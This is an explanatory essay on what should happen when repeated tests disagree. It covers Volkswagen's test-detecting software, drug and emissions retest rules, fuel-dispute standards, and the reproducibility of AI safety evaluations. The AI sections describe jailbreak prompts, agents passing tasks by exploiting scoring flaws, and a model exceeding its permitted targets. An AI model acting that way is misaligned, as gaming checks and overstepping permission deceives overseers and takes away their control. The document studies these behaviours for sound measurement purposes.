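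After Volkswagen's recall, California regulators, working with the EPA, began testing an updated car in May 2015 to check whether the company had identified the cause. The car's emissions on the road had fallen somewhat but were still far too high, and it now failed some of the certification tests. The regulators then repeatedly ran part of the standard laboratory cycle. Nitrogen oxide emissions rose as the test went on, even though the system meant to remove them was hot enough to work, and none of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for this.

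The regulators said they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company could explain the results. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the certification test and ran the full emission controls only then. The software detected the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running.

The cars met the limit in the laboratory and exceeded it on the road. Both measurements were correct, so an investigation that looked only for a measurement error would have failed. Repeating the certification test would not have helped, because the software would have recognised it each time. The regulators made progress by changing the test conditions and checking whether the proposed correction worked.

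The EPA's first notice of violation covered about 482,000 cars in the United States that emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million. In 2016 it agreed to US settlements worth up to $14.7 billion. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three federal felonies and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

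## Which result stands when no cause is found

An investigation can end with two results that still disagree and no evidence that either is wrong. Someone must still decide, for example, whether a driver may work or a ship may burn its fuel. A default rule, fixed in advance, determines which result stands. Such rules exist for drug tests, vehicles and fuel. They differ mainly because some are meant to avoid accusing an innocent person and others to avoid releasing a bad product.

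### What a fail and a pass show together

It is tempting to think that a fail and a pass cancel out. Suppose that 5% of items are defective, and that a test fails 90% of defective items and passes 95% of sound ones. A laboratory tests 1,000 items twice, and the errors in the two tests are independent. The number of items that fail first and then pass will be about

- defective: 50 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 4.5
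- sound: 950 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 45.1

An item with this record therefore has a 9% chance of being defective, up from 5% before any test. The fail counts for more than the pass because this test wrongly fails only 5% of sound items but wrongly passes 10% of defective ones. If the two error rates were equal, the results would cancel. The pass is still useful because it lowers the chance of a defect from 49% after the fail alone to 9%.

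Whether 9% is too high depends on how serious each mistake is. Rejecting every item with a mixed record wastes about ten sound items for each defective one it stops. Rejection is therefore right if accepting a defective item is more than about ten times as serious as rejecting a sound one. That would easily be true for a heart valve, but probably not for a light bulb.

If accepting a defective item is 100 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the evaluator should accept an item only when its chance of being defective is below about 1%. After one fail and two passes, that chance is 1.04%, which is slightly too high. A third pass lowers it to 0.11%.

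The chance that an item is defective also depends on the defect rate assumed before testing. If 0.5% of items are defective, an item with one fail and one pass has just under a 1% chance of being defective. If 30% are defective, the chance is 45%. Someone who wants the item released can usually argue for a low rate, so the rate should be settled before the tests.

Some of these figures change when the tests share errors. The next table compares independent tests with tests whose results have a correlation of 0.5 among defective items and among sound ones.

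| Two results | Chance of a defect, independent tests | Chance of a defect, correlated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| One fail and one pass | 9% | 9% |
| Two fails | 94% | 63% |

Dependence between the two tests makes agreement much less informative, but here it doesn't change what a disagreement means. It makes mixed results rarer by the same proportion for defective and sound items, so the ratio of mixed results from defective items to those from sound items stays the same.

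That changes if the tests share only one kind of error. If they tend to miss the same defects but raise false alarms independently, a defective item seldom fails one test and passes the other, and the chance of a defect after a fail and a pass drops to just under 5%. Rejection then makes sense only if accepting a defective item is more than about 20 times as bad as rejecting a good one. If the tests share false alarms but miss defects independently, the chance rises to 17% and the ratio needed falls to about five. An evaluator therefore needs to know which errors the tests share, as well as how many.

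### Drug tests and the risk of accusing an innocent person

Under US Department of Transportation (DOT) rules, a positive drug test becomes final if a second laboratory reconfirms it. If the first laboratory reported two drugs and the second reconfirms only one, only that one counts. If the second laboratory reconfirms neither, or fails to reconfirm a single reported drug, the medical review officer cancels the test and reports the failure to DOT. These reports can help DOT notice a laboratory whose positives often fail to reconfirm.

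J. J. Keller's *Drug and Alcohol Testing* notes that a driver doesn't normally have to give another sample when the second laboratory simply fails to reconfirm the first result. There are exceptions for doubtful samples. For example, the first laboratory may have reported that the driver substituted something for urine, and the second may find too little creatinine, a normal waste product in urine, to rule out substitution. The employer must then arrange a new collection under direct observation, without advance notice.

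The employer must also do this if the second half of the sample is missing or no laboratory can test it. The difference makes sense because a second test that finds nothing is evidence in the driver's favour, while an untested sample is not evidence either way. In both cases, the first result alone is not enough to act against the driver.

Under this default, some drivers who did take drugs will go back to work after a cancelled test. The Department accepts that risk to protect drivers from losing their livelihoods over one laboratory's mistake. The default would be much harder to defend if the second laboratory could easily miss a drug that was present, which is one reason for telling it to ignore the cutoff.

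Anti-doping rules have a similar default. Under the 2021 World Anti-Doping Code, which applies until the end of 2026, a laboratory's finding of a banned substance in an athlete's A sample does not prove that the substance was present if analysis of the B sample does not confirm it. Any provisional suspension on that charge then ends. An anti-doping organisation may still try to prove from the A sample that the athlete used the substance, but it must satisfactorily explain why the B sample did not match.

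The World Anti-Doping Agency's revised *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It keeps the system of A and B samples and adds a review of certain cases by an independent expert.

A sport also needs a rule for the time before the second result arrives. Under the rules in *Results Management*, New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission can provisionally suspend an athlete before anyone has analysed the B sample. An athlete can therefore miss a competition because of the A sample, even if the B sample later clears them.

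### Vehicle tests and the risk of certifying a dirty car

In US vehicle certification, the confirmatory result normally stands, and nobody has to show what was wrong with the original test. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confirmatory certification testing*, a valid confirmatory result becomes the official one, and the manufacturer's original result no longer counts towards compliance with the emission standards, even if the manufacturer ran both tests.

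If the EPA's own test would make the car fail, the manufacturer may request a retest. Before the retest, the manufacturer may correct certain engine settings that were wrong for the first test. The EPA then retests the car, and the new result stands.

The right to a retest after a fail makes false acceptance more likely; in the earlier example, its probability rose to 19%. The regulations partly offset this by also requiring a second test for the passes most likely to be wrong. If the EPA decides not to run a confirmatory test, the manufacturer must run one when that vehicle configuration has failed a standard before, or when the original emissions exceed a set percentage of the standard.

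The rule for cars that get no confirmatory test is weaker. If the manufacturer tests such a car several times, the last result is official, which favours manufacturers that stop testing as soon as they get a good result. The EPA may refuse data it reasonably believes is inaccurate.

A default rule determines what happens to the car, but the disagreement may also mean that the manufacturer's laboratory is unreliable. If the EPA finds that its equipment or procedures and the manufacturer's do not give matching results, it accepts no certification data from the manufacturer until someone finds the reason and the manufacturer shows that its data are valid. Under the eCFR's rules for testing heavy-duty production engines, the manufacturer can have its old data reinstated only by showing that the EPA's data were wrong and its own were right. It can also ask the EPA to reconsider the laboratory's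 disqualification by showing that it has fixed the problem.

This separation is sensible because the EPA can decide about one car without claiming to know why the results differed, and the manufacturer still has a strong reason to find out.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review of fuel economy and CO2 emission data, testing by the Administrator*, the EPA looks for two fuel economy results that match. If its first result differs too much from the manufacturer's average, the EPA tests again, running up to four tests in all. If one of its results matches the manufacturer's, the EPA's figure stands. If two of its own match, their average stands. If nothing matches after four tests, the EPA rejects the car as a source of data, so no result stands.

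Rejecting the car is the most honest response when results keep disagreeing, but repeating the test until two results match makes an accidental match more likely. The manufacturer's average and one EPA test make only one pair, while four EPA tests bring the total to ten pairs, and a match in any of them can end the testing. The regulations also let the EPA judge how large a difference is too large, so the agency could accept larger differences as testing continues.

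### Fuel disputes and the sharing of risk

A fuel dispute usually involves two parties with opposite interests and no authority over each other. The supplier's laboratory finds that the fuel meets the specification, and the buyer's laboratory finds that it does not. *Standard Practice for Utilization of Test Data to Determine Conformance with Specifications* (2021), from the American standards organisation ASTM, gives them a procedure that always produces a single value. ASTM replaced this edition in 2024 with one that has the same stated scope.

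Each party tests a sample that both have agreed to use. R is the reproducibility limit described earlier.

1. If the results differ by no more than R, the parties average them.
2. If they differ by more, the parties reject both results and test again. If the new results differ by no more than R, the parties average those.
3. If the new results also differ by too much, a referee laboratory tests the fuel. If the highest and lowest of the three results differ by no more than 1.2 R, the parties average all three.
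4. Otherwise, they average the two results that are closest together.

If the two laboratories have little bias relative to each other, only about one dispute in 400 should reach the referee. If parties often need a referee, ASTM advises them to check how they run and calibrate the test.

The last step is hard to justify. Suppose the minimum octane rating is 95.0 and R is 0.7. On the second attempt, the supplier gets 96.0 and the buyer gets 94.0. If the referee gets 95.1, the closest pair averages 95.55 and the fuel passes. If the referee gets 94.9, the closest pair averages 94.45 and the fuel fails. A change of 0.2 in one result, ordinary scatter even within a single laboratory, moves the final value by 1.1. ASTM admits that this step doesn't strictly follow statistical principles, and explains that the sample has usually run out by this stage. The step settles the dispute, but the parties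 should not rely on it to determine the octane rating.

The parties then compare the final value with an acceptance limit that they must have agreed on before testing. They set this limit by deciding how often to accept fuel whose true value is exactly at the specification limit. According to ASTM Standardization News (2012), ASTM recommends 5% for a critical specification, where the buyer needs strong assurance, and 95% for a noncritical one, unless the parties agree otherwise. At 50%, the supplier and the buyer share the risk equally.

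The choice can decide the dispute. ISO's *Petroleum and related products* (2025), a draft international standard, has an example in which the supplier's octane result is 95.1 and the buyer's is 94.7. The average is 94.9, and ASTM's formula would treat it as follows:

| Specification | Chance of accepting fuel exactly at 95.0 | Acceptance limit | Verdict on 94.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5% | 95.29 | Reject |
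| Risk shared equally | 50% | 95.00 | Reject |
| Noncritical | 95% | 94.71 | Accept |

In the ISO example, the buyer still objects, so both laboratories discard their results and test three more times. The supplier averages 95.07 and the buyer 94.90. The overall average is 94.985, which ISO rounds to 95.0, and the petrol passes.

The petrol passes only because of the rounding, so ASTM is right to make the parties agree on rounding in advance. The example also seems to exceed its own repeatability limit of 0.2, because two of the supplier's new results, 94.9 and 95.2, differ by 0.3. The supplier should have tested further. Without the 94.9, the overall average would have been about 95.03, and the petrol would have passed without any rounding.

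The draft advises caution in applying its procedure to products that may not be uniform. The final edition, ISO's *Petroleum and related products* (2026), excludes such products. This restriction matters for any default that averages results, because the average of results from two samples of an uneven product may not describe either sample.

Until a dispute reaches this procedure, a single result from the buyer must exceed the limit by a large enough margin to show a failure. *Why Precision Data Matters* (Manipuzha, 2026) gives the example of marine fuel, which may contain at most 60 milligrams per kilogram of aluminium and silicon. These come from catalyst particles that can damage an engine. The buyer's result shows a failure with 95% confidence only if it exceeds 72 milligrams per kilogram. A result of 65 is over the limit but doesn't prove that the supplier broke the contract.

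This default protects the supplier from a false claim but leaves the ship at greater risk. The allowance of 12 (0.59 R) also applies below the limit, so a single result shows with 95% confidence that the fuel meets the limit only if it is 48 or lower. An engineer who burns fuel with a result of 65 because it is "not proven to fail" is using a rule for settling claims to decide whether the fuel is safe for the engine.

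The presumption in the supplier's favour also weakens if batches keep failing by amounts within the allowance. According to ISO's draft, five such failures in a row are compelling evidence that at least one of the batches was really outside the specification. If all five batches were exactly at the limit, all five would fail only about 3% of the time.

### Averaging results that disagree

Averaging two results that agree is usually reasonable, because their difference is ordinary scatter, which averaging reduces. In fuel testing, averaging results from two laboratories reduces the allowance for 95% confidence from 0.59 R to 0.42 R. The type of average also has to suit the quantity. The EPA uses the harmonic average for fuel economy because a car that gets 20 miles per gallon in one test and 30 in another averages 24 over equal distances, not 25.

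Averaging results that disagree is much riskier. The discrepant pair of tritium results was 4,670 ± 241 and 2,620 ± 230 picocuries per litre. The usual method gives more weight to the more precise result:

mean = (x1/u1² + x2/u2²) / (1/u1² + 1/u2²)
standard uncertainty = 1 / √(1/u1² + 1/u2²)

The average is about 3,600 ± 166. It appears more certain than either measurement, although the two are six standard deviations apart. The uncertainty formula uses only u1 and u2, so it would also give ± 166 if the two results had been identical.

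The Birge ratio, named after the physicist Raymond Birge, is a common correction. It divides the scatter that the results show by the scatter that their stated uncertainties predict:

Birge ratio = √[ Σ (xi − mean)² / ui² / (n − 1) ]

Here n is the number of results. For two results the ratio equals z, so for this pair it is 6.2. Multiplying the uncertainty by 6.2 gives 3,600 ± 1,024.

The wider figure, 1,024, is more realistic but not very informative, because it is almost exactly half the 2,050 difference between the two results. This happens whenever two results have similar uncertainties, so the correction shows little more than that the answer may lie somewhere between them. Two results are also too few to estimate scatter well. An evaluator who relied only on the scatter between these two would need a 95% interval of about ± 13,000.

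The correction also assumes that both laboratories understated their uncertainties by the same factor. That could be true if both left out similar sources of error, but not if one of them made a mistake. Each laboratory's result differs from the average of 3,600 by more than four of its own standard uncertainties. The average is 37% too high if the NRC was right and 23% too low if the plant was right.

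An average can also hide an unsafe result. With an acceptance limit of 4,000, this water would pass on the average even if the plant's measurement, which is 17% over the limit, was correct. This risk is a good reason for the FDA's rule against averaging a failing result with its retests. In some cases the average doesn't match any real condition, as with Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions, which came from two different settings of the same car.

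Weighting also gives too much influence over the average to a laboratory that understates its uncertainty. If two equally good laboratories claim uncertainties of 1 and 3, the first gets 90% of the weight. ASTM limits this problem by taking each laboratory's variance from its quality-control records and weighting only when those variances differ significantly.

### Taking the worse result

The simplest cautious default is to let the worse result stand, so that an item passes only if it passes both tests. With the error rates used earlier, the effect on 1,000 items would be:

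| | Defective items accepted | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 5 | 48 |
| Two tests, worse result stands | 0.5 | 93 |

The second test stops 4.5 more defective items and rejects 45 more sound ones, again about ten sound items for each defective one. The rule is therefore worthwhile if accepting a defective item is more than ten times as bad as rejecting a sound one. If the tests have a correlation of 0.5, the rule accepts about 2.8 defective items instead of 0.5, so evaluators should not rely on it when both tests use the same method.

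If the worse result always stands, nobody can use a second test to pass an item that failed the first. The rule also leaves little to argue about when it is obvious which direction is worse, as it is for a leak or a pollutant. It isn't obvious for a drug whose strength must be between 90% and 110%. If one test gives 91% and the other 109%, neither result is worse, although they can't both be right.

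The worse result is a biased measurement, and the bias grows with the number of tests. If a car's fuel economy results scatter with a standard deviation of 2%, the lower of two results will be about 1.1% too low on average, and the lowest of ten about 3.1% too low. A manufacturer that tests its cars many times will therefore look worse, on average, than one that tests equally efficient cars once.

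This gives manufacturers a strong reason not to run a second test. In the example, an item that has passed once has about a 5.5% chance of failing a second test, and the manufacturer gains nothing if it passes again. About nine in ten of those failures would be sound items, so even an honest manufacturer can reasonably object to the test. A manufacturer whose item has failed has no reason to run a second test either, because a pass would not change the verdict. If second tests are voluntary, hardly anyone will run them, and the number of defective items accepted will return to five. A manufacturer that must run one may choose the least sensitive test available.

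The rule therefore works only if someone other than the manufacturer decides when to run a second test. For emissions, the EPA makes that decision by requiring confirmatory tests of certain cars.

The fuel economy rule for manufacturers' own confirmatory tests reduces the penalty instead by letting a manufacturer pay for another test rather than accept the lower figure. If the new result also differs by 3% or more from both earlier ones, the manufacturer must test once more or accept the lowest of the three. It must also take the carbon dioxide figure from the same test as the fuel economy figure, so it cannot combine the best figures from different tests. This is fair because a manufacturer that believes the low result was an accident can try to show it.

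Regulators can also reward a second test by accepting a smaller safety margin. Under ISO's allowances, a supplier with a single octane result needs at least 95.41 to be 95% confident that its petrol meets the limit of 95.0. If two laboratories agree, an average of 95.29 is enough.

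## Why repeated AI safety evaluations give different results

A default rule is needed only when two results really disagree, which is often hard to establish in AI safety evaluations. An evaluation usually produces one number, such as the percentage of harmful requests that a model carries out, but evaluators make many choices to get it.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, put each of 100 harmful requests from two published collections into nine kinds of jailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. Two models answered the 900 prompts, with some randomness in their choice of words. A grader, which was another language model, labelled each response as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The compliance rate is the number of compliance labels divided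 by 900.

A team that repeats an AI safety evaluation has to match the original tasks, model version, harness and any safeguards the developer runs around the model. It also has to match the number of runs, the grader and its instructions, and the rule that turns the grader's labels into a score.

Some of the difference between two teams' results is random and shrinks as the tests get larger. The rest would remain however many prompts they ran, because the teams measured different quantities or because one of their instruments is biased. A sensible first step is to estimate how much difference chance alone would produce.

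### The standard error of a difference

If two teams find unsafe rates p1 and p2 in n1 and n2 answers, the difference between the rates has a standard error of

√[ p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2 ]

Suppose a developer finds 12 unsafe answers in 200 and an outside evaluator finds 26 in 200. The rates are 6% and 13%, a difference of 7 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is 2.9 points, so the two results are 2.4 standard errors apart. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than 2% of the time.

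The formula assumes that the answers are independent. They rarely are, because evaluators often write several versions of each request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If each request appears in m versions and their answers have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 40 requests in five versions each, a correlation of 0.25 doubles the variance. The standard error rises to 4.1 points, so the same difference is 1.7 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. With nine versions of each request, as in Bin Safi's experiment, a correlation of 0.125 would double the variance.

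In Bin Safi's study, one model gave something other than a refusal 58.1% of the time for requests from one collection and 42.8% of the time for requests from the other. Adjusting for the different topics in the two collections reduced the gap to 11.4 points, and the confidence interval for the adjusted gap includes zero. The adjusted gap would be more than three standard errors if the 900 answers were independent, but they came from only 100 requests.

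### When both teams use the same prompts

If both teams use the same 200 prompts, the formula above is the wrong one, because some prompts are more provocative than others and both teams faced the same provocative ones. The teams should match their results prompt by prompt and look only at the prompts where the verdicts differ. Let b be the number of prompts that produced an unsafe answer only in the first test, and c the number that did so only in the second. McNemar's test then uses

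z = (c − b) / √(b + c)

The totals of 12 and 26 can hide quite different patterns:

| Unsafe in both tests | Only in the first (b) | Only in the second (c) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 26 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 16 | 3.3 |

In the bottom row, the second test repeated ten of the twelve original findings and added sixteen more. Chance is unlikely to explain that, so a search for the cause would start with the sixteen prompts that produced the new findings. Readers can't do this analysis if a team publishes only its totals.

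Pairing helps only if the two tests tend to fail on the same items. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) used a paired test to compare commercial models with a crude rule on 1,200 cases. In each case, the model had to say whether a photograph made a request dangerous, for example by showing that a person asking for advice on photographing trains was standing on the track. The rule used only the image's size in pixels. It was right 82.3% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 78.8% of the time. The p-value for this difference is 0.028 with the paired test and 0.030 with the unpaired formula, so the model and the rule seem to have made largely unrelated mistakes. Two runs of the same model would normally share many more of their mistakes.

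The paired test is also narrower because it shows only whether the teams got different results on these prompts, and a different set might not show the same gap. If the prompts are versions of a few requests, the teams still have to account for the similarity among them.

### Rare unsafe answers

Evaluators often look for behaviour so rare that the standard error formula becomes unreliable. If a team finds no unsafe answers in 100, the formula gives an uncertainty of zero.

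Fisher's exact test avoids this problem. Suppose the first team finds no unsafe answers in 100 and the second team finds 3 in 100. If the two true rates are equal, the three unsafe answers were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 200. The chance that all three fell in the second team's half is 12.3%, and the chance that all three fell in the first team's half is the same, so the p-value is about 0.25 and the difference is not statistically significant.

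Two tests that find 0 and 3 unsafe answers in 100 may still lead to opposite decisions. If the developer has promised not to release a model with an unsafe rate above 1%, the model passes the first test and fails the second. The two mercury readings on either side of the limit pose the same difficulty, but here neither test can settle whether the true rate is above 1%. A result of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as 3.6%, and a result of 3 in 100 is compatible with one as low as 0.6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 independent prompts with no unsafe answers.

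A larger test would also show whether the teams really disagree. At the same rates, 0 in 200 and 6 in 200 give a p-value of 0.03.

### Identical runs with different results

Identical runs can give different answers even when evaluators set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked several models to judge whether an AI agent had behaved safely, and repeated each request three times at temperature zero. Depending on the model, 0.7% to 6.8% of the pairs of repeated verdicts disagreed.

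Random flips largely cancel out in a summary score because some verdicts change from safe to unsafe and others from unsafe to safe. If 6.8% of 200 verdicts flip, about 14 change, but the number of unsafe verdicts typically moves by only about four, or 1.8 percentage points.

Hardware adds a little more variation. Barrios and Barrios scored 130 cases on two graphics processors, one in a laptop and one in a server. The final labels, safe or unsafe, matched in 128 cases, but only 37% to 41% of the scores behind them agreed within the tolerance of 0.05 that Barrios and Barrios had set in advance. The largest difference was 0.375 on a logarithmic scale, enough to move a model's probability of "unsafe" from 50% to 59%. An evaluator who needs only the labels can probably ignore the difference in hardware, except in cases close to the threshold.

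Small scatter can change a ranking. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight models by how consistently they described the structure of a prompt. This isn't a safety task, but safety evaluators publish similar rankings, often based on as few prompts. Sarkar then drew 10,000 new sets of prompts at random from the originals and ranked the models again on each set. The worst model stayed last in 99% of the usable draws. The top two kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The apparent winner had completed only three prompts and the runner-up 22. A second study would therefore contradict the first if it ranked the worst model at the top, but not if it only reversed the top two.

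The choice of statistic also affects how much results vary between runs. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, reran an earlier study of whether GPT-3.5 could find security flaws in computer code. Over 30 runs of one configuration, accuracy (the share of all verdicts that were right) stayed between 50% and 54%, while precision (the share of flagged items that really had a flaw) ranged from 50% to 82%. The earlier study reported a precision of 75.2%, which falls within that range, but almost any plausible figure would, so the match is weak confirmation. Angermeir and colleagues also advise caution about it.

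### Model versions that change or disappear

A model's name often covers several versions. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 studies from two software-engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 18 used OpenAI models and seemed to provide everything needed to repeat the work. Only five of the 18 could be run, of which two reproduced in part and three did not reproduce.

The largest gap was in a study of translating code between programming languages. The original study reported that 79.9% of translations from Python succeeded, but in 15 new runs, 95% of the results fell between 45.6% and 55.3%. The original result is almost 25 points above the top of that range, which random variation cannot explain. The original study reported using GPT-4 without specifying a version, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one. They also had to assemble the software that ran the translated programs, so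 the model version is a plausible but undemonstrated cause of the gap.

In another study, a method for improving code summaries had performed better than a simpler method in Java, Python and PHP. In the reruns, it still performed better in Java but did worse in the other two languages. A changed version can therefore reverse a conclusion as well as shift a score.

Sometimes the model version that was first tested is no longer available. When Sarkar checked in August 2026, about ten weeks after the measurements, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight ranked models. A drug laboratory keeps part of the original sample for retesting, but a team that evaluates a model on someone else's servers can keep only the recorded answers. It can grade those again, but it cannot collect more once the model is withdrawn.

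### Safeguards on or off

Developers often run filters and monitors around a model, and the model with these safeguards is a different test item from the model alone. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* compares two of the company's models on a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the targets it has permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

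If an outside team had tested Sol with its safeguards on and found 5%, that would not have contradicted the 48% measured without them. The 48% describes the model's own tendency, which matters if someone steals the model or gets around the filters, while the 5% would describe what ordinary customers are exposed to. Comparing Sol with Astra is fair only if both were tested with the same safeguard setting, and the sentence that gives the two rates specifies the setting only for Sol.

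### One model and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model must work out by playing. It measures ability rather than safety, but evaluators test for dangerous abilities in much the same way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores come from different harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's model, and the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize also ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort:

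| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two main scores measure different quantities, so the difference between them is not a discrepancy. ARC Prize describes the Standard harness as a way to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter as a way to see how well a model performs with its developer's own tools. Both scores can be right, and their average would not describe performance under either condition.

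No single factor converts scores from one harness to another. Switching harness multiplies the score by about 1.6 at maximum effort and by 5.6 at low effort, and the factor also differs between models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

The two main scores differ in effort as well as harness, because 99.9% comes from high effort and 62.7% from maximum effort. At maximum effort, where only the harness differs, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. The 99.9% is also the best of six scores that show no clear trend with effort, so some of its lead over the others may be luck.

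People confuse the two measurands. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The proper comparison therefore puts Astra's score at eight times Sol's, not almost thirteen times.

The harness used for a safety decision should depend on the question the developer is asking. If that question is whether a model could help an attacker, and attackers would have access to the features in the Provider Adapter, the higher score is the relevant one. A low score from a confirmatory test with a minimal harness could then be falsely reassuring, because the test would not have measured that risk.

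Testing software can also cause failures that seem to come from the model. Sarkar first reported that models from two developers were inaccessible, then found that the software timed out after 60 seconds, which was the most likely reason. In a follow-up with 11 models, eight failed to return a usable answer when Sarkar limited their output to 1,500 tokens (short pieces of text), and all eight succeeded when the limit was 8,000. In a safety evaluation, a grader might well count an answer that stops early as harmless.

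### The grader

Bin Safi gave the same 900 responses to eight graders with the same instructions. Since the responses were fixed, any difference between the compliance rates had to come from the graders.

| Grader | Compliance, first model | Compliance, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
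| gemini-2.5-flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| claude-opus-5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

For the first model, the highest rate is almost 25 times the lowest. The three smallest graders usually labelled compliant answers as evasions. Their instructions described an evasion as a reply that deflects into fiction, role-play or general education without giving harmful detail. Many of the jailbreaks asked for harmful detail in the form of a story or a history lesson, and the small graders seem to have based their labels on that form.

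More grading runs would not have revealed the problem. When Bin Safi ran the three small graders three times and took the majority label, no grader's compliance count changed by more than three. Two teams grading with Llama-3.1-8B would have agreed almost perfectly that the second model was safe.

The usual check on a grader, comparing its labels with a reference, could also have missed it. On the second model, Llama-3.1-8B matched the labels of gemini-2.5-flash, which Bin Safi used as a reference, for 78% of responses. But the reference labelled only 14.2% of the responses as compliant, so a grader that never used that label could still have agreed with the reference up to 85.8% of the time. Bin Safi proposes publishing how often each grader used each label, which takes no extra work and makes a count of zero hard to overlook.

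The ratio of 25 compares graders with each other and does not show how far any of them was from the truth. Bin Safi also had people label samples of the responses. Scaled up to the full sets, these labels gave compliance rates of 27.1% for the first model and 28.2% for the second, higher than any grader's. The samples carried only as much information as 59 and 33 independent responses, so the 95% intervals run from roughly 16% to 38% and from 13% to 44%. These intervals cast serious doubt on the four lowest graders in the table but are too wide to choose among the other four.

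### The grader's instructions

A grader applies a written policy, and two teams may word the same policy differently. To measure the effect of wording, Weng and colleagues separated three kinds of change in verdicts. They repeated identical requests to measure how often verdicts flipped at random. They then reworded the policy, and three annotators had to agree unanimously that its meaning was unchanged. Finally, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

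| Grader | Flips on identical repeats | Extra flips after equivalent rewording | Flips from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The first column of percentages shows random variation, and the last shows the effect of a changed measurand. The middle column shows grader error, since neither the agent's behaviour nor the policy's meaning had changed. Without the repeats, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked almost as sensitive to wording as Gemini 3 Flash, with 7.9% of verdicts flipping compared with 8.7%, even though most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips were random. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front flipped an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts.

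Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that graders respond about equally strongly to real and cosmetic changes. For every grader, the move from strict to lenient flipped at least three times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewording, and almost all of those flips went from unsafe to safe, as they should have. The cosmetic effect is still large enough to matter when a result is near a safety threshold.

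The wording of the instructions can affect results more than the hardware does. When Barrios and Barrios repeated their main measurement on a second processor, one measure of how well the models ranked dangerous scenes above safe ones changed by no more than 0.001. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning moved one model's score on that measure from 0.859 to as low as 0.800, although they had predicted a change of at most 0.03.

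### The rule that turns labels into a score

Evaluators also have to decide how to classify answers that fit no category well. Some responses in Bin Safi's experiment explained how to protect card data when the request was for ways to steal it. Counting such replies as evasions instead of refusals raised one grader's non-refusal rate by 8.9 points. Together with two other decisions made after the labelling, it raised the rate from 42.3% to 58.7%. The compliance rate rose only from 21.8% to 22.0%, so two teams that made these decisions differently would have reported very different non-refusal rates but nearly the same compliance rate.

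Combining several rounds of testing also requires a rule. Sarkar measured some prompts more than once and could keep either the round with the larger budget or the earliest one. Both rules are defensible, but the choice changed the results of four of the eight models and moved the share of cases in which a model repeated itself perfectly from 27.6% to 20.5%.

The choice of rule is especially important when an AI agent cheats. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It completes 50 as intended, passes 20 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and fails 30.

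| Treatment of the 20 cheated tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Count as successes | 70% |
| Leave out | 62.5% |
| Count as failures | 50% |

All three scores come from the same runs and differ only in how they treat cheating, so there is no discrepancy to investigate. The 70% measures how often the agent satisfies the scoring program by any means, and the 50% measures how often it does the work as intended. The 62.5%, which leaves out the runs where the agent cheated, is the hardest to interpret. The agent may cheat mainly on tasks it could not otherwise complete, and leaving those out raises its score. If two teams report 70% and 50%, they should compare their rules for cheating before they look for a fault in either test. For a safety decision, the most important figure may be the 20% of runs in which the agent cheated.

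### When the model recognises the test

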